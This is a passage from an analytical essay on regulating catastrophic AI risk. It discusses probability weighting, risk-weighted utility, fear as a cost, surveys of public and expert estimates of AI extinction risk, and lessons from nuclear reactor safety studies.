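Regulators more often face a small but real risk than one estimated at almost zero, as in Happyville. Suppose specialists estimate a 0.2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion, and a $30 billion safety rule would cut that chance to 0.1 percent. The rule's expected benefit is 0.1 percent of $10 trillion, or $10 billion, so it fails a cost-benefit test.

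Under the weighting formula that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, people act as if a 0.2 percent chance of a loss were about 1.35 percent and a 0.1 percent chance were about 0.84 percent. By this measure, the rule's cut from 0.2 to 0.1 percent reduces the decision weight by about half a percentage point. That reduction is worth about $51 billion, so the rule passes the cost-benefit test.

| How the regulator counts the danger | Fall in the probability or weight | Benefit | Does the rule pass? |
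|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, with the specialists' estimate | 0.1 points | $10 billion | No |
| Decision weights, with the specialists' estimate | 0.51 points | $51 billion | Yes |
| Expected value, if the true risk is five times the estimate | 0.5 points | $50 billion | Yes |

The last two rows are nearly equal, so a government could not tell them apart by asking people whether they support the rule, or even how much they would pay for it. One supporter might accept the specialists' figure and give it extra weight. Another might go strictly by expected value and think the specialists have underestimated the danger. Better evidence could change the second supporter's mind or prove her right.

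The rule breaks even if the true risk is three times the estimate, so the estimate need not be badly wrong for the rule to pass. It also breaks even if the regulator thinks the estimate is equally likely to be correct or five times too low, because the average fall in probability is then 0.3 points. An overestimate matters less, since the $10 billion benefit can shrink only to zero but could grow by much more. A regulator who doubts a very small estimate may therefore find a strict rule worthwhile without giving probabilities any extra weight.

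The $51 billion figure includes prospect theory's weighting of probabilities but not its curve for the size of losses, which shrinks very large ones. With that curve included, a person would pay only about $25 billion for the rule, and the rule fails again. (Maximin also rejects it, since the catastrophe remains possible either way.) So anyone who says government should respect how people weigh rare disasters has to decide whether it should also respect their limited sense of how much worse a huge disaster is than a large one.

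### Taking the weights out

Whether the $51 billion should count depends on whether probability weighting is a mistake. Kahneman and Tversky, the psychologists who described it, thought it was. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, recalls their 1979 statement that such departures from expected utility must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". They offered prospect theory as a description of how people choose, not as a recommendation.

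If weighting is a mistake, an analyst can try to remove it and keep the rest of what people want. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, showed how to do this for two standard ways of measuring how much an outcome matters to someone. In one, the person names the probability at which a gamble would be as good as a sure outcome, and in the other, she names the sure outcome that would be as good as a given gamble. The two methods should agree, but in practice they do not. In their experiment, the discrepancy disappeared when they corrected the answers for the biases that prospect theory describes. They proposed the corrections for cases where nobody can help people reconsider their answers.

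Suppose a survey found that the public would pay $51 billion for the AI rule. An analyst who ignored probability weighting would divide that by the 0.1-percentage-point fall in probability and conclude that people valued avoiding the catastrophe at $51 trillion. If she corrected for the weighting, she would divide by the fall in decision weight instead, recover the $10 trillion, and multiply it by 0.1 percent to get $10 billion. This correction keeps the public's view of how bad the catastrophe is and drops only their treatment of the odds.

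The agreement between the two measurements after correction is decent evidence that the correction removes a distortion. But the correction relies on the 1992 curve, which is unreliable for probabilities as small as 0.1 percent, so both the original estimate and the correction would be guesses at that level.

### Weighting without any risk

A newer argument that weighting is a mistake comes from an experiment in which some choices involved no risk. In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) showed people sets of 100 boxes. In one task, 10 boxes held a loss of $25 and 90 held nothing. Under one payment rule, the computer opened one box at random, so the person faced a 10 percent chance of losing $25. Under the other, it opened every box and divided the total by 100, so the person lost $2.50 for certain. Oprea calls the second version a deterministic mirror of the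 first.

Someone who dislikes risk could sensibly pay more than $2.50 to avoid the gamble, but nobody has a good reason to pay that much to avoid a certain loss of $2.50. Yet the 184 people in the main experiment overvalued small shares of a loss or gain and undervalued large ones in both the gambles and the mirrors, and the pattern was 97 percent as strong in the mirrors. People who showed it strongly in one version tended to show it strongly in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14 percent showed it in the gambles but not in the mirrors.

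Oprea concludes that much of what looks like a preference for or against risk is a shortcut people use when something is hard to value, and that analysts should keep such patterns out of welfare analysis and policy design. When the stakes were raised fivefold in a test with university students, the pattern shrank in both the gambles and their riskless mirrors, and it was 82 percent as strong in the mirrors as in the gambles.

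In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) thought that many subjects had misunderstood the task, since 75 percent made at least one error on the questions that checked their understanding. Among the other 25 percent, the median person valued the mirrors at what they paid out and the gambles as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn added on his blog Data Colada that 21 percent of the subjects gave incoherent answers, such as a higher price for a 10 percent chance of $25 than for a 90 percent chance, compared with about 3 percent in earlier studies.

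Simonsohn also explained how confusion could imitate probability weighting. A person who picks answers carelessly from a list tends to land near the middle. The correct price for a 10 percent chance of $25 is close to the bottom of the list, so careless answers are too high, while for a 90 percent chance they are too low. A group of people hardly paying attention would therefore produce something like the probability weighting curve.

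Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the questions were meant to train people, who were corrected and made far fewer errors as they went along. He also showed that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among people who made no errors on the questions, the average valuation of the mirrors still departed from the correct amount in the direction prospect theory predicts, and those who misvalued the mirrors still tended to misvalue the gambles in the same way. Simonsohn (2025), in *"Complexity" 2*, defended the median. Both results can hold because most of the careful subjects valued the mirrors correctly, while a minority made errors that were mostly in the same direction.

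In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea also argues that careless answering is no objection to his account, since it is one of the shortcuts the mirrors were meant to detect. This is a fair point about his own data, but it applies to earlier studies only if people were as careless in those. George Wu, one of the critics, ran a simpler test in which people chose between two options, a format where careless answers pull the results toward an even split. Simonsohn reports that people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when the choice involved real gambles, but not when it involved mirrors.

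The largest study of this kind of inference also counts against it. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with more than 4,000 people that tested ordinary caution over small bets and the tendency to become less cautious when the odds of both options shrink in proportion. In the version that checked people's understanding as they chose, those who wrongly described a riskless task as risky picked the seemingly safe option 71 percent of the time. The others picked it 53 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent that would show no pattern. In the choices that did involve risk, caution was just as strong among people who had understood the task perfectly. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that the patterns matched mainly because some people mistook the riskless tasks for gambles, so the match does not show whether their attitude to real gambles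 is an error.

They do not claim to have shown that the attitude is sound. Their check for misunderstandings missed a substantial share of the bad choices in riskless tasks, where they could identify bad choices with certainty, and it may miss more in risky ones. They also did not test rare losses. The smallest probability Oprea tested was 10 percent, fifty times the chance of catastrophe in the AI example.

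Wakker accepts Oprea's basic result but denies that it threatens prospect theory. He says Kahneman and Tversky derived their theory from general principles of perception, so they would have expected similar errors without risk. He and Oprea agree that analysts should not build weighting into policy. Wakker's conclusion does not depend on the mirrors, because he judges weighting against expected utility, and a departure from expected utility can be irrational even when it appears only under risk.

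### A price that depends on the packaging

The most direct argument against using decision weights in policy doesn't depend on experiments. The weights can give the same protection different values depending on how it is divided into rules. Suppose ten different disasters each have a 0.1 percent chance of happening, each would cost $10 trillion, and no two can happen together. If ten separate rules each remove one disaster, a regulator who values them one at a time with the 1992 formula finds each worth about $84 billion, or $840 billion in all. If a single law removes all ten, it removes a 1 percent chance of a $10 trillion loss, and the same formula values it at about $400 billion, less than half as much.

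Nobody could defend that difference as a value the public holds. A lobbyist could also exploit it by splitting a danger into parts, much as listing more ways to die makes a danger seem more likely. But the argument is against weighing each rule separately, and a government could give extra weight to bad outcomes without doing that.

### Buchak's defense of caution

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a rational person can give extra weight to bad outcomes. She says that expected utility ignores how the possible results of a choice are spread out, which people may reasonably care about. Two people can agree on how good and how likely each outcome is, yet one may care more about making sure that things do not go badly, while the other may accept a worse worst case for a better chance of a very good result. Buchak thinks that neither is irrational, because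 probabilities and values alone do not settle how much a gain in the good cases should make up for a loss in the bad ones.

Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst outcome and adds the improvement over it, scaled down by a function r of the probability of getting that improvement. For a single disaster with probability p, the value of a situation is

value = u(disaster) + r(1 − p) × [u(no disaster) − u(disaster)]

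where u measures how good an outcome is. If r(q) equals q, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(q) is q squared, the disaster gets a weight of 1 − (1 − p)², which for small risks is about twice its probability. The AI rule would then be worth about $20 billion and would still fail. With r(q) equal to q to the fourth power, the weight is about four times the probability, the rule is worth about $40 billion, and it passes.

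A person with the fourth-power function would value a 50% chance of winning $100 at only $6.25, assuming each dollar matters equally to her, and hardly anyone is that cautious. Someone who wants to quadruple the weight of rare disasters and still treat everyday gambles normally needs a function that is steep near certainty and gentler in the middle. Buchak's theory allows such a function, but a general dislike of risk is not enough to justify it.

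The packaging problem does not arise if the regulator applies the theory as intended, to all the possible outcomes of each policy. She would value the ten rules together and get the same total however many bills they were split into. This answers the complaint about consistency but makes the method harder to use, because no official sees all of a government's risks at once. In effect, Buchak's theory justifies a steady policy of caution, but not the habit of overpaying for each small protection as it comes along, which is what the laboratory curve describes.

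Buchak's theory has a drawback that matters for regulation. A cautious person who follows it will sometimes turn down free evidence before making a choice, because the evidence might mislead her into a gamble that turns out badly. Buchak accepts this. A regulator who used the theory could occasionally have a reason to skip a cheap safety test, because the result might wrongly reassure her. People who think more information can never make a rational decision worse see this as a reason to reject the theory.

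The theory also permits caution but does not require it, so it does not tell a government whose attitude to follow when citizens differ. Buchak's 2017 article *Taking Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* proposes that someone choosing for other people, without knowing their attitudes to risk, should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. A doctor, for example, would normally take fewer risks with a stranger's health than he might with his own. This supports a strict rule for frontier AI if the danger is the only thing at stake. When the rule would also delay a treatment, sick people face a bad outcome either way, and caution on their behalf may favor allowing the model that would bring the treatment sooner.

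### Fear as a cost

Fear harms people even if the thing they fear never happens. Adler (2004), in *Fear Assessment*, proposes counting this harm the way regulators already count headaches, coughs and nausea. An analyst would predict how many "fear-days" a rule would remove and multiply them by a standard price per day, taken from interviews about what people would pay to avoid one. Adler wants officials to weigh fear alongside deaths, injuries and compliance costs, rather than let popular perceptions determine regulation.

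Suppose 100 million people each spend ten days a year noticeably worried about an AI catastrophe and would pay $10 to avoid each day of worry. Their fear costs $10 billion a year. If the $30 billion rule removed a fifth of that fear, the relief would be worth $2 billion a year. Over ten years, without discounting, that would cover the $20 billion by which the rule fell short on expected value. These numbers are invented but not absurd, so fear could decide a close case.

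Much depends on whether the rule would reduce the fear. If it halved the chance of catastrophe, the fear of people who neglect probabilities would not fall by half. They might even worry more, taking the new rule as a sign that the government knows something they don't. Judging rules strictly by how many days people spend afraid would then favor noticeable measures over effective ones.

An analyst also has to avoid counting relief twice. Happyville's residents would each pay $1,000, partly for fewer cancers and partly to stop worrying. A director who trusts her assessors can count only the second part, so her answer to Portney's question lies somewhere between zero and $1 million. The exact figure would be hard to find, because she would have to ask residents what they would pay to stop worrying if the water were no safer, and people who believe the water causes cancer would probably find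 that question absurd.

Counting fear would also reward deception. For a few hundred dollars, the director could install an empty metal box at the waterworks, announce that the water was now pure, and remove as many fear-days as the real system would. Most people would think this wrong even if nobody found out. A government that puts a dollar value on fear therefore needs a separate rule against lying to its citizens.

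Adler compares fear with headaches, but fear is useful in a way that headaches are not, because it leads people to take precautions and to demand them from others. If specialists have underestimated a danger, a campaign that calms the public removes many fear-days but also removes pressure that might have led someone to check the estimate. The price per fear-day would have to reflect the chance that the fear is right, so the analyst would again depend on the estimated risk.

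## Does the public overweight catastrophe from AI?

Anyone who wants to correct public fear of AI assumes that the fear is too large. Checking this requires knowing how likely the public thinks a catastrophe is, how likely specialists think it is, and how far to trust the specialists. American pollsters asked about AI repeatedly in the autumn of 2026, but they mostly asked how worried people were.

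### What pollsters asked

In a Quinnipiac University Poll, 73 percent of adults said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Twenty-five percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

In an online poll for Politico between September 13 and 15, Public First asked 2,064 adults how great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent called it "almost certain", 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent moderate. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22 percent saw a very small risk or none.

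Two other polls asked about concerns milder than extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow development but not stop it. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, which Fortune reported in October, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent at about the right speed and 8 percent too slowly.

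The September polls came at a tense moment. Landymore recounts that a researcher had just left Anthropic, accusing it of "gambling with our lives", and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. If an availability cascade was under way, pollsters probably polled people near its peak. But some answers had hardly changed. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026. The share was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. It jumped to 52 percent in 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, and has stayed within two points of that since.

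Fear of extinction has been less steady. The pollster YouGov has asked Americans several times since 2023 how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth".

| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults the question less than two weeks after an open letter, signed by Elon Musk and many researchers, called for a pause in AI development. Concern was slightly lower when YouGov (2023) asked again in November. MarketingProfs, a marketing publication, reported the low point of 36 percent, and YouGov (2025) reported a later rise. The smaller surveys have a margin of error of about three points, so the ten-point fall is probably real. Concern fell while AI models were improving quickly, which suggests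 that it follows the news more closely than what AI can do.

The worry has also started to divide people by politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals but went from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives. Both groups saw the same three years of AI progress, so something besides the evidence must have shaped at least one group's answers. Kahan's theory of cultural cognition would predict that people who already distrust industry find its dangers easier to believe. Some conservatives may also be following President Trump, who has played down the fears.

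The partisan split over AI catastrophe is smaller than the one over guns. In Politico's poll, 70 percent of Kamala Harris voters and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk of destruction by AI, and the two groups were equally likely to call it almost certain. Partisan differences are wider when pollsters ask about AI's risks in general. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans thought the risks were very serious.

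### Why "concerned" is not a probability

A parent can be very concerned about a child falling from a high window and still think it unlikely. People can answer YouGov's question by saying how much they worry, given the odds as they see them, or by saying how terrible the end of humanity would be. Those who answer the second way should say "very concerned" whatever the odds.

Small differences in wording also matter. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, which is true if there is even a tiny chance of it doing so. YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race. In the same month, Quinnipiac found 73 percent of all adults concerned, while YouGov found 61 percent even among liberals.

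Concern about AI also does not show how much people care about it compared with other issues. When the magazine The Argument discussed its poll of voters on AI, one speaker feared that it would take a crisis for the issue to matter more to the public. In April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of human extinction worried more Americans than AI did. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents could pick up to three of the most likely causes, and 55 percent picked nuclear war, 34 percent climate change and 26 percent a pandemic.

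Many people who say they fear AI are thinking of people misusing it. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. More familiar harms worry far more people than extinction does. In March 2026, YouGov found that 84 percent were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 41 percent about a technology ending the human race.

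These answers do not seem to reflect a general dread of AI. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in education by 64 percent to 27 percent, but they split almost evenly over health care, 45 percent to 43 percent. The fear does not seem to come from unfamiliarity with AI either. In the YouGov survey that MarketingProfs reported, 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI feared extinction, compared with 36 percent of everyone. However, people judge their own knowledge poorly, and those who fear AI may read more about it.

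Politico's scale comes closest to a probability, because it asked people how large the risk was. The median answer was "moderate". A critic who takes that to mean 10 percent will think the public badly overestimates the danger, but if it means 1 percent, the public's estimate is close to that of many specialists. The 17 percent who said "almost certain" are easier to judge, since hardly any specialist would agree with them. However, some of them may have been expressing anger at AI companies, and the question set no date by which humanity would be gone.

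### Asking for numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly asks a panel of AI experts for probabilities. It puts some of the same questions to the public and to superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the ninth round, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026.

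One question was about the probability that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median member of the public put it at 35 percent, the median expert at 62 percent and the median superforecaster at 70 percent. Experts and superforecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. On this question the public is less alarmed than the specialists, so a government that corrected public opinion toward their estimates would have to make people more worried.

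The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's population within a five-year period. Their answers depended on how fast AI improves. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put the chance at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work, the figures rise to 1, 5 and 10 percent. The experts often disagreed about how people would respond to the danger. Some expected smaller disasters to push governments into protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

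The institute's summary gives the public's estimate only for the smaller event. The larger catastrophe would also count as a major harm event, so a consistent person cannot think it more likely. The median member of the public should therefore put the chance of the larger catastrophe by 2050 at no more than 35 percent. That limit rules out very little, since it is seven times the experts' figure for rapid progress.

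Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked Americans how likely AI is to wipe out humanity by 2100. The median answer was about 15 percent, though the most common answer was about 1 percent. The closest figures from specialists come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that superforecasters and experts on dangers to humanity argued in teams for months, with prizes for good reasoning. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left.

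| Median forecaster | AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 | AI causes extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.1% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 12% | 3% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 2% | not reported |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 10% | not reported |
| American public | not reported | about 15% |

Taken at face value, the public's figure for extinction is five times the experts' and about forty times the superforecasters'. Together with the answers about smaller disasters, this suggests that the public sees less difference in likelihood between small and extreme disasters than experts do. Experts think a disaster that kills dozens is much more likely than not, and one that kills a tenth of humanity is many times less likely. The public thinks the smaller disaster is less likely than experts do, yet its figure for extinction is nearly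 half its figure for the smaller disaster. The comparison is rough because the surveys asked different people in different years and used different deadlines. But the pattern is what we would expect if people judge AI by films, which show the end of the world more often than smaller disasters such as a power grid failure.

### An estimate that depends on the answer box

The 2022 tournament also gives a reason to doubt the public's percentages. Its organizers asked members of the public how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100 from any cause. People who answered as a percentage gave a median of 5 percent. Others, who answered as "one in" some number and saw examples of low probabilities for comparison, gave a median of less than one in ten million.

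The two answers differ by a factor of more than 500,000. In the example of the $30 billion AI rule, the catastrophe cost $10 trillion. A 5 percent chance of that catastrophe is an expected loss of $500 billion, while a one in ten million chance is an expected loss of $1 million. A government that wanted to follow the public's beliefs would not know which figure to base its spending on.

A likely explanation is that people do not have a number in mind until someone asks for one. A person who thinks extinction is very unlikely looks for a small percentage and thinks of 1 or 5. Few people would type 0.00001. Examples such as the chance of dying in a rare accident make lower answers easier to give, but may also push them too low, because odds of one in millions start to look normal. So there is no more reason to treat the low figure as what people really believe than the high one. The public's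 median for extinction from any cause was also lower than the 15 percent that Rethink Priorities found for AI alone, although AI cannot be more likely to cause extinction than all causes together. The surveys reached different people, but the mismatch is hard to explain if the answers measure a settled belief.

This makes overestimation difficult to prove. If a critic cites the 15 percent, a defender of the public can reply that the survey format produced it. The same objection applies to anyone who cites the figure as a considered judgment that deserves respect. Probably only people's ranking of the dangers stays the same across survey formats, and even that may change once they have had time to discuss the subject.

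### Which specialists to compare with

Experts are vulnerable to the same problem. Four of the seven earlier estimates of the danger listed in the tournament's briefing on AI were exactly 5 percent. Forecasters with no better idea could stay near that number and feel sensible, the same anchoring that Viscusi and Hamilton found among Superfund officials. The experts may also have been unusually worried already. About 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and that movement treats AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity.

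Superforecasters' record is also limited, because it comes mostly from questions about politics and economics over months or a few years. On at least one question about AI, their forecasts were too low. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, while the experts' was $65 million. OpenAI seems to have spent around $60 million on GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. A group that underestimates how fast AI improves will probably underestimate its dangers too. But estimating those dangers also requires judging whether people would lose a struggle with AI, and AI engineers have no special training in that.

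Months of argument did not close the gap between the two groups. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find out why. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent. Estimates from surveys of AI researchers fall in between. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reported a median of about 5 percent for extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

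The meaning of "catastrophe" also varies from one panel to another. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The experts in the 2026 forecasting panel gave a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity no more than a 1 percent chance by 2030. The two groups almost certainly had different events in mind, but people who read only that "experts warn of catastrophe" in a newspaper can't tell which kind of event is meant.

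Whether the public overestimates the risk of extinction therefore depends on which specialists one consults. Almost any percentage the public gives looks far too high next to the skeptics' estimates, but Rethink Priorities' 15 percent is lower than the worried participants' figure for a somewhat broader event. Critics who dismiss the fear as a panic need to explain why the lower estimates are right. Those who accept that no such number is reliable enough to guide policy cannot consistently call the public's number too high.

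### Believing in a danger and refusing to run it

Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely can still want strict rules, because she does not think faster AI is worth even a small chance of one. Quinnipiac's figures show that many Americans are in roughly this position. It found that 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, while 73 percent were concerned about human survival. So at least 13 percent of adults, or about half of those who did not say they were concerned, still wanted the standards.

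In Politico's poll, 63 percent of adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 48 percent wanted to pause development, so at least 15 percent saw such a risk without favoring a pause. Some may have doubted that a pause would work or feared that China would not join it, and others may have wanted AI's potential benefits. If belief in the danger does not determine which policies people want, correcting that belief might change their demands less than critics expect.

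People often want less risk than they have, even from things they do not dread. In the 1970s, Fischhoff and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters how acceptable they found a list of risks, and the members generally thought current levels were too high. The demand for safer AI partly reflects a wish for most technologies to be safer, so it does not by itself show that people have misjudged AI's risks.

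Gardiner's version of precaution applies only when people care little about the gains they would lose, so it matters what the public would give up for safety. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same about promoting innovation. Half is too many to say that the public hardly cares about the gains. But the poll let people call everything important, so it could not show what they would choose if they had to give something up for safety. Quinnipiac came closer to a real choice by offering four speeds of development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

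Distrust probably explains some of this caution. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none. Gallup (2026) found that 27 percent trusted businesses a lot or somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent a year earlier. Yet according to The Express Tribune, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they are saying, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. People can reasonably distrust these leaders and still believe their warnings, since people tend to believe a seller who admits that his product is dangerous but need not trust him to make it safe.

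### Whether doom stories crowd out present harms

Albergotti argued that people who believe warnings of extinction will miss the real risks. If he is right, fear does damage even when nobody acts on it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this idea in three experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described harms it already causes, such as bias, or emphasized its benefits, and were then asked how concerned they were about various dangers.

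Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. People worried much more about present harms regardless of which headlines they had read. This agrees with polls, in which twice as many people worry about misinformation as about extinction, and is evidence against the idea that fear of catastrophe makes the public ignore other concerns.

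The experiments do not show what happens in a legislature. A person can add a new worry without dropping an old one, but a committee has a fixed number of hours and a budget. Fear of AI could use up both, as Kuran and Sunstein thought fear of waste dumps had, even if voters stayed just as worried about everything else. Hoes and Gilardi also measured people's reactions soon after they saw a few headlines, and years of headlines may have a different effect.

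### The argument that people worry too little

Some writers think people underweight the risk of extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone, argued in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008) that people expect the kinds of events they can remember, and nobody remembers an extinction. People also respond weakly to the number of lives at stake. In a study he cites, people said they would pay about $80 to save 2,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. He also thought people reason differently about extinction, so that someone who would never hurt a child might ask whether humanity deserves to survive.

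People find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although adding detail can never make a story more likely. In 1982, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that US-Soviet relations would then be broken off. They gave a higher figure than a second group, which estimated the probability of a break in relations for any reason. The same mistake would make a step-by-step account of how AI might kill everyone more believable, to experts as well as to the public.

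Jonathan Wiener, a law professor, made a more political version of the argument in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016). He gave three reasons why societies neglect rare global disasters. People have no examples to recall, and large numbers of deaths numb them. The law also fails to deter those who might cause such a disaster, because no court would survive to hold them liable. Wiener expected experts to worry more than the public about these dangers, the reverse of what Slovic found for nuclear power.

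For AI, the evidence on Wiener's prediction is mixed. The 2026 forecasts for an event that kills 50 people fit it, though he had a much larger disaster in mind. The public's 15 percent estimate for extinction contradicts it, but asking people for odds instead might have produced answers that supported it. His claim that people lack examples is also weaker now, because two decades of films, three years of chatbots and repeated warnings from company executives have made an AI catastrophe easy to imagine, even though none has happened. His point about deterrence has held up better, because it concerns companies' incentives and doesn't depend on how frightened the public is.

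People can also underweight extinction by judging its probability correctly but caring too little about what it would destroy. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to compare peace, a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the last two was much greater than the difference between the first two, because only extinction ends all future generations. Less than a quarter of participants agreed that this difference was greater.

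The answers changed with the framing. About half of the participants took Parfit's side when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences, and about three quarters did when told that the survivors' descendants would enjoy a very good future. Those who first disagreed seem to have been thinking mainly of the victims, as most of us do after a disaster. The reminders may have corrected an oversight, but the second also assured people that the future would be very good, which nobody can know in real life. Someone who thinks that governments owe most to people now alive has also not made a factual error.

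If people's reduced sensitivity to larger losses is an oversight, correcting public opinion requires more care. Suppose the public puts the chance of extinction at 15 percent, five times the experts' correct estimate of 3 percent. If prospect theory's curve for losses also made extinction feel about a fifth as bad as it is, the two errors would roughly cancel. A government that adopted the experts' probability but kept the public's sense of how bad extinction would be could then do less about AI than a 3 percent chance of extinction justifies.

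## What the record of nuclear power shows

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can check whether the public or the specialists judge that danger better. With nuclear power, their judgments can be compared with what happened. When asked in the 1970s to rank a list of risks in American life, laypeople put nuclear power near the top, while specialists put it in the lower half. Reactors have since run for half a century, with serious accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Either group could have been wrong about how often reactors fail or how much harm a failure does.

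### How often reactors melt

American officials knew early on that a reactor accident might kill thousands of people. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory study, which found that 3,400 people could die if a reactor lost its cooling water and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and called the probability of such an accident "exceedingly low", around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

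In 1972 the AEC began a more careful estimate under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulating reactors in 1975, published the result that year as the *Reactor Safety Study*. The study used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of a system and works back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Engineers had data on how often pumps and valves fail, so they could calculate the chance of an accident that had never happened. They put the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. They thought their probabilities might be too high or low by a factor of five.

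Multiplying the chances of separate failures gives the correct chance of them all happening together only if the failures are independent. Suppose two backup pumps each fail one time in 100. If they fail independently, both will fail one time in 10,000. But if one in ten of each pump's failures comes from something that disables both pumps, such as a flood, both will fail about one time in 1,000. Engineers call failures with a shared cause common-cause failures.

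After Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings about the study, and especially its summary, the NRC set up an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but found the error bounds "greatly understated". They could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. The study overstated the danger by giving no credit to workers who improvise their way out of trouble, but understated it by handling common-cause failures badly. The electricity industry's research institute disagreed in its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, arguing that the study's figures were probably too pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four.

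In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC paid too little attention to small leaks and human errors, although the study had identified both as important. In 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test for which the operators had switched off safety systems. Lewis and colleagues had also doubted the study's conclusion that earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. In 2011 an earthquake sent a tsunami over the sea wall at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the water knocked out the backup generators, and three reactor cores melted.

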